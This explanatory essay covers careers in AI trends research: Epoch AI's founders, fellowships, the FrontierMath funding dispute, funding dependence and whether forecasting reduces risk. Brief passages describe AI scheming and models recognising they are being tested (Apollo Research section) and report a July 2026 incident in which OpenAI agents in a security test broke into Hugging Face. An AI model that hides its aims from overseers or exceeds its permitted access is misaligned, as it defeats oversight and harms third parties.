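GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. It gives the number of fellows as both 81 and 74, but either figure means fewer than one fellow for every 200 applications. A person's chances over a year may be a little better, since they can apply to more than one of the three cohorts. Places have grown slightly faster than applications, and GovAI planned for about 100 fellows in 2026.

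About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, though GovAI can choose from thousands of people, and many of those it picks would probably have found such jobs anyway. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered £12,000 and help with travel, which made it accessible to people without savings. GovAI could sponsor visas and had no strict degree requirements, and it listed "comfort in expressing uncertainty" among the qualities it wanted.

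GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers practical projects for people who would rather not do research. Outside organisations, which in summer 2026 included AISI, propose some of the projects. GovAI also has one-year posts for researchers, which supported 15 people in 2025. It has lent staff to the UK's science department and the OECD, which lets researchers try government work without giving up their research jobs.

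The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had 27 fellows in 2025, five of them senior. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists a lawyer, a former UK Treasury official and a mathematician among them. A few had done work very close to trends research, such as Brendan Halstead, who had built a model of AI progress with the AI Futures Project. At least four had already worked with GovAI or been fellows there, so one fellowship may make the next easier to get.

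Horizon and TechCongress are more direct routes into government. TechCongress places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices. Horizon has separate tracks for Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It doesn't require policy experience, and its past fellows include data scientists. Its 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) on Longterm Wiki, an automatically checked reference site.

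Horizon advertises that nearly 100% of its fellows find a host organisation. This is reassuring for someone with an offer, but it doesn't show how hard offers are to get. Horizon planned to make most of its offers for 2027 by the end of November 2026, after written questions, interviews, references and a short paid test. Someone who starts a portfolio project now would be preparing for a later cohort.

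## Where do trends researchers go next?

Epoch's founding team in 2022 had seven members. Their later jobs are a fairer guide to where this work leads than a list of impressive careers, because the team includes people who stayed at Epoch.

| Founder | Position | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Epoch, chief executive | December 2026 |
| Anson Ho | Epoch, senior researcher | December 2026 |
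| Eduardo Roldán | Epoch, software engineer | May 2026 |
| Pablo Villalobos | GovAI, research scholar | November 2026 |
| Lennart Heim | Independent researcher and adviser | May 2026 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, founder | June 2025 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize, co-founder | June 2025 |

Three of the seven researchers were still at Epoch, two had started their own organisations, one had joined a research organisation that works on AI governance, and one worked for himself. None worked in government or at a large AI company. Epoch AI's staff profiles of Jaime Sevilla and Anson Ho are recent, but the entries for Hobbhahn and Besiroglu are about 18 months old, and either could have changed jobs since.

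Seven people are too few to estimate the odds well. If one in ten trends researchers went into government, there would still be a 48% chance that none of these seven had done so. If one in three did, the chance would be about 6%. So government is probably not the usual destination, but it could be a fairly common one. Founders are also unusual because they have more reason than an ordinary employee to stay with the organisation they built, and they may be more likely to start another.

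### Lennart Heim: from counting chips to advising governments

Heim has gone further into policy than the other six. He trained as a computer engineer, and his early jobs included operations work at Polaris Ventures and a research fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to The Org's *Lennart Heim*. He took up forecasting because he wanted policy recommendations to rest on evidence. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, an interview about his methods, he describes attending a workshop where people practised on questions such as how many cows there are in the world. He then joined a public forecasting site run by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and met a group every two weeks to forecast together.

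After helping to found Epoch, Lennart Heim moved to GovAI and worked on compute governance, which uses access to chips to regulate AI. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he used trend data to answer the objection that nobody could enforce limits on large training runs. He said that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. A regulator could therefore work through the cloud companies that rent out the chips, starting with a register of everyone who had more than 5,000 of them.

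In the same interview he described telling officials things they didn't want to hear. He said policymakers "just always love hardware" and tend to assume that a safety mechanism built into a chip will work. He had to explain that computer security is generally poor and that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to tamper with it.

RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government, employed him from January 2024 to December 2025. He led its team on compute and taught AI policy at its graduate school. By May 2026 he was working independently in Washington and still advising both governments and AI companies. (GovAI's staff page hadn't caught up by late November and still placed him at RAND, which is a warning to anyone who tracks careers this way.)

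Timing made much of this possible. The United States had begun restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and few people had spent years measuring what such chips were used for. Heim told RAND that export controls depend on two propositions, that AI systems will need compute and that hardware will keep improving. Both are claims about trends. If chips improve quickly, a fixed limit on the performance of exported chips goes out of date, much as a fixed compute threshold does. Someone who starts measuring compute now will find more people already working on it than Heim did.

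### Into think tanks and policy research

James Sanders made a more ordinary move, which more people could copy. He was a quantitative trader at Susquehanna International Group before he joined Epoch, where he studied trends in AI capabilities and infrastructure. On 18 December 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence and foreign policy, announced that he was joining as a research associate (CNAS, 2025).

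His experience suited the work CNAS was already doing. In the previous year it had published reports on the smuggling of AI chips to China and on building computing capacity in partner countries. Both subjects require estimates of how many chips are in each place. At CNAS he could also use such estimates to make recommendations to policymakers, which is part of its purpose. Epoch as an organisation doesn't make recommendations.

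CNAS hired Daniel Remler at the same time. He had spent three years at the State Department, where he led AI policy and helped write the department's first strategy on technology diplomacy. Sanders therefore started alongside a colleague who knew how a proposal gets through a government department, which is hard to learn by analyzing data. Remler's move also shows that people go in both directions, as does Tom Cunningham's from OpenAI's economics team to METR.

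Villalobos stayed closer to research. He had helped Sevilla start the original database, and at Epoch he studied how language models improve with scale and better algorithms. He now works on threat modelling, according to GovAI's *Pablo Villalobos*, which means working out in detail how somebody could use AI to cause harm and what they would need. His earlier work is relevant because the speed of algorithmic progress affects how soon an attacker with little money could afford a dangerous AI capability.

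GovAI's *Team* page also lists the quantitative researchers Bharat Chandar, second author on Stanford's study of young workers, and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote an October 2026 Epoch report on the revenues of Chinese AI companies. At GovAI, such people can work on policy questions while continuing the research they are good at.

### Starting something new

Hobbhahn left Epoch to found Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Apollo also works on model testing, control and governance. Testing a model for scheming differs from plotting compute against time, but both involve deciding what conclusions a measurement can support. For example, a model that behaves well in a test might be safe, or it might have recognised that it was being tested.

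Besiroglu was associate director of Epoch AI and co-authored GATE, the growth model it released in March 2025. By 5 June, when Epoch published Sevilla's account of the organisation, he and three other employees had left to found Mechanize, a start-up that makes data for training AI to automate work. Losing four people to one company must have been a setback for an organisation as small as Epoch.

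Researchers can move fairly easily from measuring automation to promoting it. Before the split, Epoch had piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work. Building a benchmark requires realistic tasks and a reliable way to score the results, and so does training a model by trial and error. Someone who can write a good test of office work can therefore also write training material for it. People disagree about whether anyone should, and Sevilla says that Epoch's own staff are divided on whether advancing AI will turn out well for society.

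Sevilla treats both departures as natural, though he says that Epoch isn't meant to be an incubator. If employees want to make money from work they did there, Epoch may negotiate a deal with them at a fair price. Someone taking a first job at a trends group may find that colleagues who use the same methods want very different things from AI. Experience there can lead to a job at a safety laboratory or at a company trying to speed up automation.

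### Into government

The closest well-documented example of a route to a senior government post is through GovAI, which does some forecasting but is mainly a governance research group. Jade Leung helped found and lead it, then worked at OpenAI. She is now chief technology officer of AISI and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Geoffrey Irving also came to AISI from an AI company, so both knew how developers work before joining the government.

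The pattern is similar among the wider group of 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows on GovAI's page. Four work at Google DeepMind, and only Leung is described as holding a post in a government department or agency. The list isn't a full record of former staff, and some affiliates were never employees. Officials may also have to give up outside affiliations, in which case the list would understate how many people went into government.

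Trends researchers in particular might plausibly stay outside government because a ministry can read Epoch's estimates for free, or commission new ones, without employing the person who makes them. But an outside researcher can't easily sit in an internal meeting, notice that a draft rule uses the wrong definition of a model, and argue about it that afternoon. The AI Office's advertised posts in foresight and quantitative analysis suggest that at least one regulator now wants someone on staff who can.

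Secondment lets researchers work in a government office for a fixed period without resigning from their current employer. Markus Anderljung went from GovAI to the UK Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist and advised on how Britain should regulate AI. His publications include a survey of when machine-learning researchers expect AI to reach various milestones, so he is at least a partial example of a forecaster in government.

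He later returned to GovAI, where he is a principal researcher. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* also lists him as a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. That role probably gave him more direct influence over the wording of rules than most published papers could. The drawback of a secondment is that the host office sets the work and access usually ends on the last day. A researcher may not want to interrupt a two-year project for a one-year secondment.

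### Advising without leaving

Many researchers influence policy without changing jobs. Staff at Epoch AI do this through paid consultancy. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and spends the profits on its public data. It prefers clients who are about to make important decisions about AI, especially governments.

Private work for a client can still produce public data, as it did when ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned Epoch to study compute trends. Epoch gave ARIA a short private report on its strategic questions and released the data it had collected, so other researchers can check the data but not the advice. Sevilla was wary of testing models before release, because the developer might require a confidentiality agreement that stopped Epoch from sharing what it learned.

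Expert pools are another route into governance work. Heim and Sevilla helped write the Joint Research Centre's study of compute thresholds while Heim was at RAND and Sevilla was running Epoch, so they advised the EU without moving to Brussels. Writing groups work similarly. Anson Ho contributed to two editions of the International AI Safety Report while at Epoch, and Stephen Clare, a GovAI affiliate, is lead writer of the next one. Standing expert groups take less time. Heim and Anderljung have both sat on groups at the OECD, one on computing and climate and the other on AI futures.

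Sevilla has also done policy work through a second organisation. *Jaime Sevilla*, a profile by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, listed him in late 2024 as interim director of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which advises on managing global risks in Spanish-speaking countries. This let him work on policy without involving Epoch, but few people can run two organisations for long.

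Outside advice works best when the question is narrow and factual, such as how many models exceed a threshold. It works less well when the text of a rule changes every week, because an outsider may see a draft only after officials have settled the point that mattered.

### What gets in the way

Pay has become a bigger obstacle as the field has grown. In 2022, Epoch offered $60,000 for entry-level roles and $80,000 for senior ones, less than many of the salaries the AI Office advertised in 2025. Now the top of the AI Office's range is barely above the bottom of Epoch's range for researchers, although lower tax on EU salaries narrows the gap. Engineers can earn even more. Torre's *Software Engineer, Benchmarking at Epoch AI*, a reposted job notice, lists a salary of $150,000 to $225,000. AISI pays more than the AI Office, so it can compete better.

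Nationality can disqualify a skilled applicant. Sevilla is Spanish, as Henshall reported, so he could apply to the AI Office but not to most US federal posts. Think tanks and independent work are therefore especially important for foreigners who want to influence US policy, though they should first check whether an employer sponsors visas.

Security clearance adds delay and paperwork. Applicants normally have to account for their finances and foreign contacts, and someone who has advised several governments will have more to explain than someone who has only published papers. This need not disqualify them, but someone hoping to move when a particular bill comes up may not have clearance in time, so it makes sense to ask early which parts of the job require it.

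Conflict-of-interest rules particularly affect trends researchers because the organisations they study are often also their clients. As an independent researcher, Heim can advise governments and AI companies at the same time. An official generally can't, and may have to sell shares or stay out of decisions that affect a former employer. A researcher who understands chip demand well enough to advise on it may well have invested in chip companies.

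Past funding can raise questions too. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch held back. Epoch at first disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked, which it now calls a mistake. An official who had worked on the benchmark would need to disclose that history before judging an OpenAI model's score on it.

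A public record of forecasts can help or hurt. Forecasting sites often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and sees eight of them happen, averages 0.16. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A good record over many questions is hard to fake, and unlike a reference, it doesn't depend on knowing the right people. Heim's record made him one of the forecasting site's "Pro Forecasters", and RAND interviewed him partly to learn how to recruit and train others.

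But the forecasts that matter most to governments take years to resolve, so a good forecasting score usually comes from shorter questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, which Heim's group predicted correctly. Longer forecasts can cause problems for a job candidate before anyone knows whether they are right. In September 2025, Sevilla and his colleague Yafah Edelman discussed 10% GDP growth in a podcast on AI progress to 2040. GATE, which Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu all worked on, produces even faster growth much sooner on its default settings. A finance ministry considering any of these researchers for a job would easily find those numbers, and the candidate would need to explain which were predictions and which were only a model's output.

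## Does this work do much to reduce AI risk?

Trend research reduces risk only indirectly, by helping somebody else make a better decision. Four things have to be true:

1. Someone with power over AI lacks good information.
2. The research reaches that person in time.
3. The person decides something differently because of it.
4. The different decision makes AI safer.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of Epoch's analyses would tell a decision-maker something new, half of those arrive in time, and one in ten of those changes a decision. If 60% of the changed decisions lower risk and 40% raise it by the same amount, the net improvement equals 20% of the changed decisions. That gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.005, or one net improvement for every 200 analyses. Epoch published about 100 outputs in 2025 for about $5 million, so each net improvement would cost around $10 million.

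These inputs are invented, and a better version of a major law could be worth far more than $10 million. But the calculation shows that whether the changed decisions raise or lower risk can matter more than how many there are. If 80% of them lowered risk instead of 60%, the benefit would triple with the same number of readers.

### Does anyone decide differently?

People outside the AI companies have the greatest need for information. Sevilla argues in Epoch AI's account of its mission that, by default, most knowledge about AI would stay with a few people who work closely on the technology, while policymakers and journalists would get "only a limited and delayed view". This argument is convincing for a legislator with two advisers and no access to unreleased models, but less so for AISI, which tests models before the public sees them.

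Epoch AI has briefed officials in Washington and London, but the evidence that its research changes their decisions is much weaker. The ten testimonials in its report on 2025 came from its own survey of users, so people who found the research useless were unlikely to appear. None of the ten people quoted worked for a government, and none described a specific decision that the research had changed.

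Two of them did describe decisions that the research feeds into. Luke Muehlhauser manages AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. He said its grantmaking depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive, and that Epoch's reports often supply numbers for that analysis. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said his company uses the benchmark-linking method behind the ECI to understand its unreleased models, and that this supports many kinds of decisions. His colleagues were also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he wasn't sure they would use it. But Coefficient Giving is Epoch's main donor and Google DeepMind paid for the method's development, so neither man is a disinterested source.

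Even when this research clearly influences decisions, it may not reduce risk. A chart of rapid progress might persuade one government to require safety tests and another to race ahead of its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* drew on Epoch's work and argued for a US government project to build superhuman AI. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, also used Epoch's work, but mainly warns about a race to build such AI. Sevilla accepts this: "I will not agree with all the decisions that our work will inform." He argues that people who know more will make better decisions on average, which is plausible but hasn't been tested for AI.

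### Do investors and AI companies benefit more?

Epoch AI publicly lists 13 clients. Five are AI companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Blitzy), two are investment firms (Bridgewater and Sequoia), three are public bodies and three are research organisations. Sequoia paid for research on scaling up reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. If that research helps Sequoia choose better AI companies to fund, it could speed up development of the technology that many of Epoch's donors worry about.

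Epoch explains that gains on its AI and semiconductor stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means Epoch profits when AI companies do well.

One reply is that Epoch is too small to affect the pace of AI much. Companies and investors already have enormous incentives to build larger models, as Sevilla argued soon after Epoch's launch. Epoch's staff also said at the time that they had dropped projects or cut details from articles at least three times because of possible harm. But Epoch's small size may also limit how much it can reduce AI risk.

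A free chart of AI trends probably adds more to what a congressional office knows than to what an investment firm knows. The firm can pay several companies for analysis of AI and will get most of the information anyway, which the office usually can't do. This favours research that answers officials' questions, such as how many developers a regulatory threshold would cover, over research on which training methods will scale best.

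### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built for OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI paid for 300 problems. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online tools such as Overleaf. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work.

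Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only around the launch of its o3 model on 20 December. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems, and OpenAI said o3 solved just over 25%. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but still didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them.

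In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell all of them.

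Epoch's assurances about the test were also weaker than they first sounded. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen, which it could use for independent checks, but Epoch's lead mathematician said his team was still developing that set. He personally believed OpenAI's score but couldn't yet vouch for it. OpenAI would still see the questions, though not the solutions.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept it. Gary Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). An OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't used the problems to guide o3's development at all.

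The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The earlier score may still have been accurate, since the released model was different and the set of problems had changed. But the difference in scores shows why buyers and officials need a tester who isn't the developer.

A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. For example, if OpenAI's researchers can run the test on 20 small experimental models, they can keep the designs that score best. An outside tester who reports one score for each finished model helps them much less. This was the most serious argument on LessWrong that FrontierMath had sped up AI, and it applies to any good benchmark that a developer can run freely.

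Others in the discussion thought the acceleration was small and that informing the world was worth it. Commenters estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. OpenAI could easily have paid someone else that much for similar problems, so the direct effect on progress was probably slight. The damage to trust was more serious, because some contributors might have refused to help if they had known who would have access to their work.

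In June 2025, Sevilla promised that Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. It would also tell all contributors who was paying and name the funders of every benchmark it released. The promises didn't change the terms for Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. But Epoch held back 20 of those problems (40%), compared with 17% of the original 300.

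OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In June 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors. Errors in a test's answers can mislead people even when there is no conflict of interest.

### The criticism of Mechanize

When Besiroglu and his colleagues announced Mechanize in April 2025, they said they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy". They put the potential market at $60 trillion a year, the amount the world's workers earn. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the announcement all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the development of the most advanced AI.

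The announcement shows only that skills learned at Epoch are useful for building training data. Still, donors who wanted to make AI safer had paid for some of that experience, which is a drawback of funding the work. A benefit to weigh against it is Apollo Research, a safety organisation started by another of Epoch's founders.

Some of the anger arose because many people in AI safety had wrongly assumed that Epoch shared their aims. Sevilla wrote in the debate that he had started Epoch to learn more about AI and its risks, and had since become more sceptical of the risks. A donor or job applicant who cares mainly about safety should therefore ask what a group's leaders believe rather than infer it from the subject they study.

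### Is neutrality worth the cost?

Epoch responds to both criticisms by arguing that people trust its figures because it takes no side. If it published only results that favoured caution, officials who wanted faster development would stop listening. Shared facts are especially useful in a legislature, where an adviser to one party needs numbers that the other party won't dismiss.

Staying neutral on policy also means giving up most control over whether the research makes AI safer, because others decide how to use the results. And it doesn't protect an organisation from financial conflicts of interest. FrontierMath hurt Epoch's reputation, even though Epoch had recommended no policies, because readers didn't know who had paid for it.

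The argument for neutrality is strongest when a group such as GovAI or CNAS turns the figures into proposals. If no such group is working on a decision, an accurate and neutral chart may not affect it.

### Would someone else publish the figures?

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that he knew of no other organisation in Epoch's niche. He has an interest in saying so, but nobody was maintaining a comparable public record when Epoch's founders began theirs.

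Their early work therefore probably made a large difference. The position is now more mixed:

| Figure | Who else could produce it | What the public would probably lose without Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and prices of current models | Artificial Analysis, the developers | Little |
| Length of task that AI can complete | METR, AISI | Little |
| Training compute over many years | Developers, each for its own models | A consistent and open record |
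| Chips and data centres | Commercial research firms | Free access to the data and methods |
| How people use AI | AI companies, statistical agencies | Some independent surveys |

Commercial firms have good reason to track data centres, because investors will pay for the results, but less reason to give the data away or explain every assumption. AISI and the company teams have better access than Epoch, but can't or won't publish much of what they see. If Epoch closed, many of the numbers would still exist, but fewer people could check them.

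### Incidents and politics in 2026

Other influences on policy are often stronger than good data. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order containing the 10^26 FLOP threshold, along with dozens of Biden's other policies, as Meyer noted. He is very unlikely to have done so because of a new estimate of training compute.

Similarly, in 2026 the EU kept its 10^25 threshold despite the trend data and its own experts' advice, but postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI as part of a political effort to simplify regulation.

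Incidents can also influence people faster than charts do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and no trend chart has had a comparable public effect on a developer. Some people who had followed the arguments about AI risk for years said the incident was what made the danger feel real to them.

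Public evidence suggests that events and politics moved policy more than trend data did in 2026. It probably understates the data's influence, because a chart may shape an official's thinking without appearing in any document, while an incident's effect is easier to trace. Incidents and trend data can also influence policy together. Two months before the attack, AISI had published its estimate of how fast AI was improving at hacking, so officials already had evidence that such abilities were growing quickly. Research is most likely to matter if it is finished before an incident, when nobody is asking for it, and is easy to find in the week afterwards.

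### Who pays for the work?

Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent about $5 million, 70% more than the year before. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded it another $22,732,096 for general support. The grant would cover about four and a half years at the 2025 rate of spending, but only about 16 months from the start of 2027 if spending kept growing by 70% a year.

Epoch AI lists its donations of $70,000 or more:

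| Donor | Total listed, 2022 to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.65 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $0.6 million |
| All others with a stated amount | $0.97 million |

Coefficient Giving therefore accounts for about 96% of the listed donations. The list excludes client payments, so Epoch's actual dependence is a little lower. Even so, Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants equalled 83% of everything Epoch raised from donors and clients that year. All the other listed donations since 2022 would pay for about five months of Epoch's work at the 2025 rate.

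Epoch can depend on one donor without that donor dictating its results. Most of the money is for general support rather than a particular study, and Epoch insists on editorial independence over anything it publishes. Coefficient Giving also uses the figures for its own grants, so it has reason to want them to be accurate. Subtler influence is the greater concern, because researchers who know which questions interest their main donor may choose those questions without being asked, and few would be comfortable publishing a report that the donor's strategy was wrong.

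The donor could also change its priorities. Epoch would then have to cut staff or rely more on clients, many of which are AI companies and investors. A large grant postpones this problem, but it may make it worse later if Epoch hires more people than it could pay without that donor.

### What does one more researcher add?

Epoch's 2025 spending comes to about $240,000 for each of its 21 full-time staff, including equipment, contractors and all other costs. Whether another researcher is worth that depends on what would happen without them. If a strong second applicant would do 80% as much good in the same job, the person hired adds only the remaining 20%, plus whatever good the second applicant does elsewhere instead. If Epoch would otherwise leave the post empty, the person hired adds nearly all the good they do in the job.

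The new grant makes the second case more likely, since Epoch can now afford more people. But a typical new hire will add less than the average, because the team has already taken on many of the most obvious questions. Choosing a neglected task helps. For example, because so many organisations reuse Epoch's data, an independent check on its compute estimates could be more useful than another chart based on them. Someone outside Epoch may be better placed to do that check.

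### What do career advisers and critics say?

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, rates forecasting research as a "Recommended" path in *Forecasting research and implementation* and says it may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have an impact. The review mostly covers ways to improve human judgement, such as training forecasters and combining experts' opinions, so it supports trend research only by analogy.

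Its questions about fit are still useful, including whether you could get a job in a relevant part of government, whether you know how to influence choices inside a bureaucracy, and whether you can work alone on a research project for days at a time. 80,000 Hours' separate job-board entry, *Epoch AI*, says that Epoch wants to enable better governance by informing people about the timing of AI developments. It links to reviews of careers in both AI policy strategy and forecasting. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving has also funded it, so its endorsement and Epoch's big grant aren't fully independent signs of the field's value.

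The harshest recent criticism is *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold. The author estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author argues that forecasters can't name important decisions their work has clearly improved, while people working on other causes can point to results such as hens freed from cages or laws passed. The author also warns that forecasting is fun, which makes it easy to mistake for useful work.

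Most of that money went to forecasting platforms, tournaments and research on judgement, not to databases like Epoch's. But the demand for evidence of an improved decision applies to Epoch too, and Epoch hasn't publicly met it. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of his organisation's influence is confidential. The one public example he gave was that its forecasts helped inspire Coefficient Giving to fund better AI benchmarks. That is a changed decision, though by a donor in the same small community.

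An older objection is that forecasting draws people away from solving the problem. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* made this case in 2022 about a prize for forecasting arguments. A working method for controlling advanced AI would lower the risk directly and change the forecasts too. The objection applies most to people who could plausibly help find such a method.

### Who should choose it over the alternatives?

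Technical safety research is probably the better choice for someone who can do original machine-learning work, because a method that makes AI safer is useful even if governments respond badly. A good statistician or economist who would be an average machine-learning researcher has a stronger case for studying trends, because a trends team may lack someone who can spot a misleading sample or explain an uncertainty interval.

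Trend research overlaps with evaluations, and METR's time horizons belong to both. Testing a particular model for dangerous abilities informs decisions more directly, because it gives a company or regulator something to act on before release, but it also requires more engineering. Someone who prefers assembling evidence from many sources to building and running experiments will probably contribute more through trend research.

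Anyone who already has a good offer from the AI Office, AISI or a legislator's staff should usually take it, unless they expect to be much better at producing evidence than at working in a bureaucracy. The case for trend research is weakest on whether published figures change decisions, and that is where an insider can help most.

The answer also depends on career stage. 80,000 Hours pointed out in May 2026 that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage, so people should weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. A senior official who left to spend two years building a database could miss the chance to influence the most important decisions. A graduate with no access to those decisions would lose much less, and could use the two years to learn how the figures work before applying to the offices that use them.
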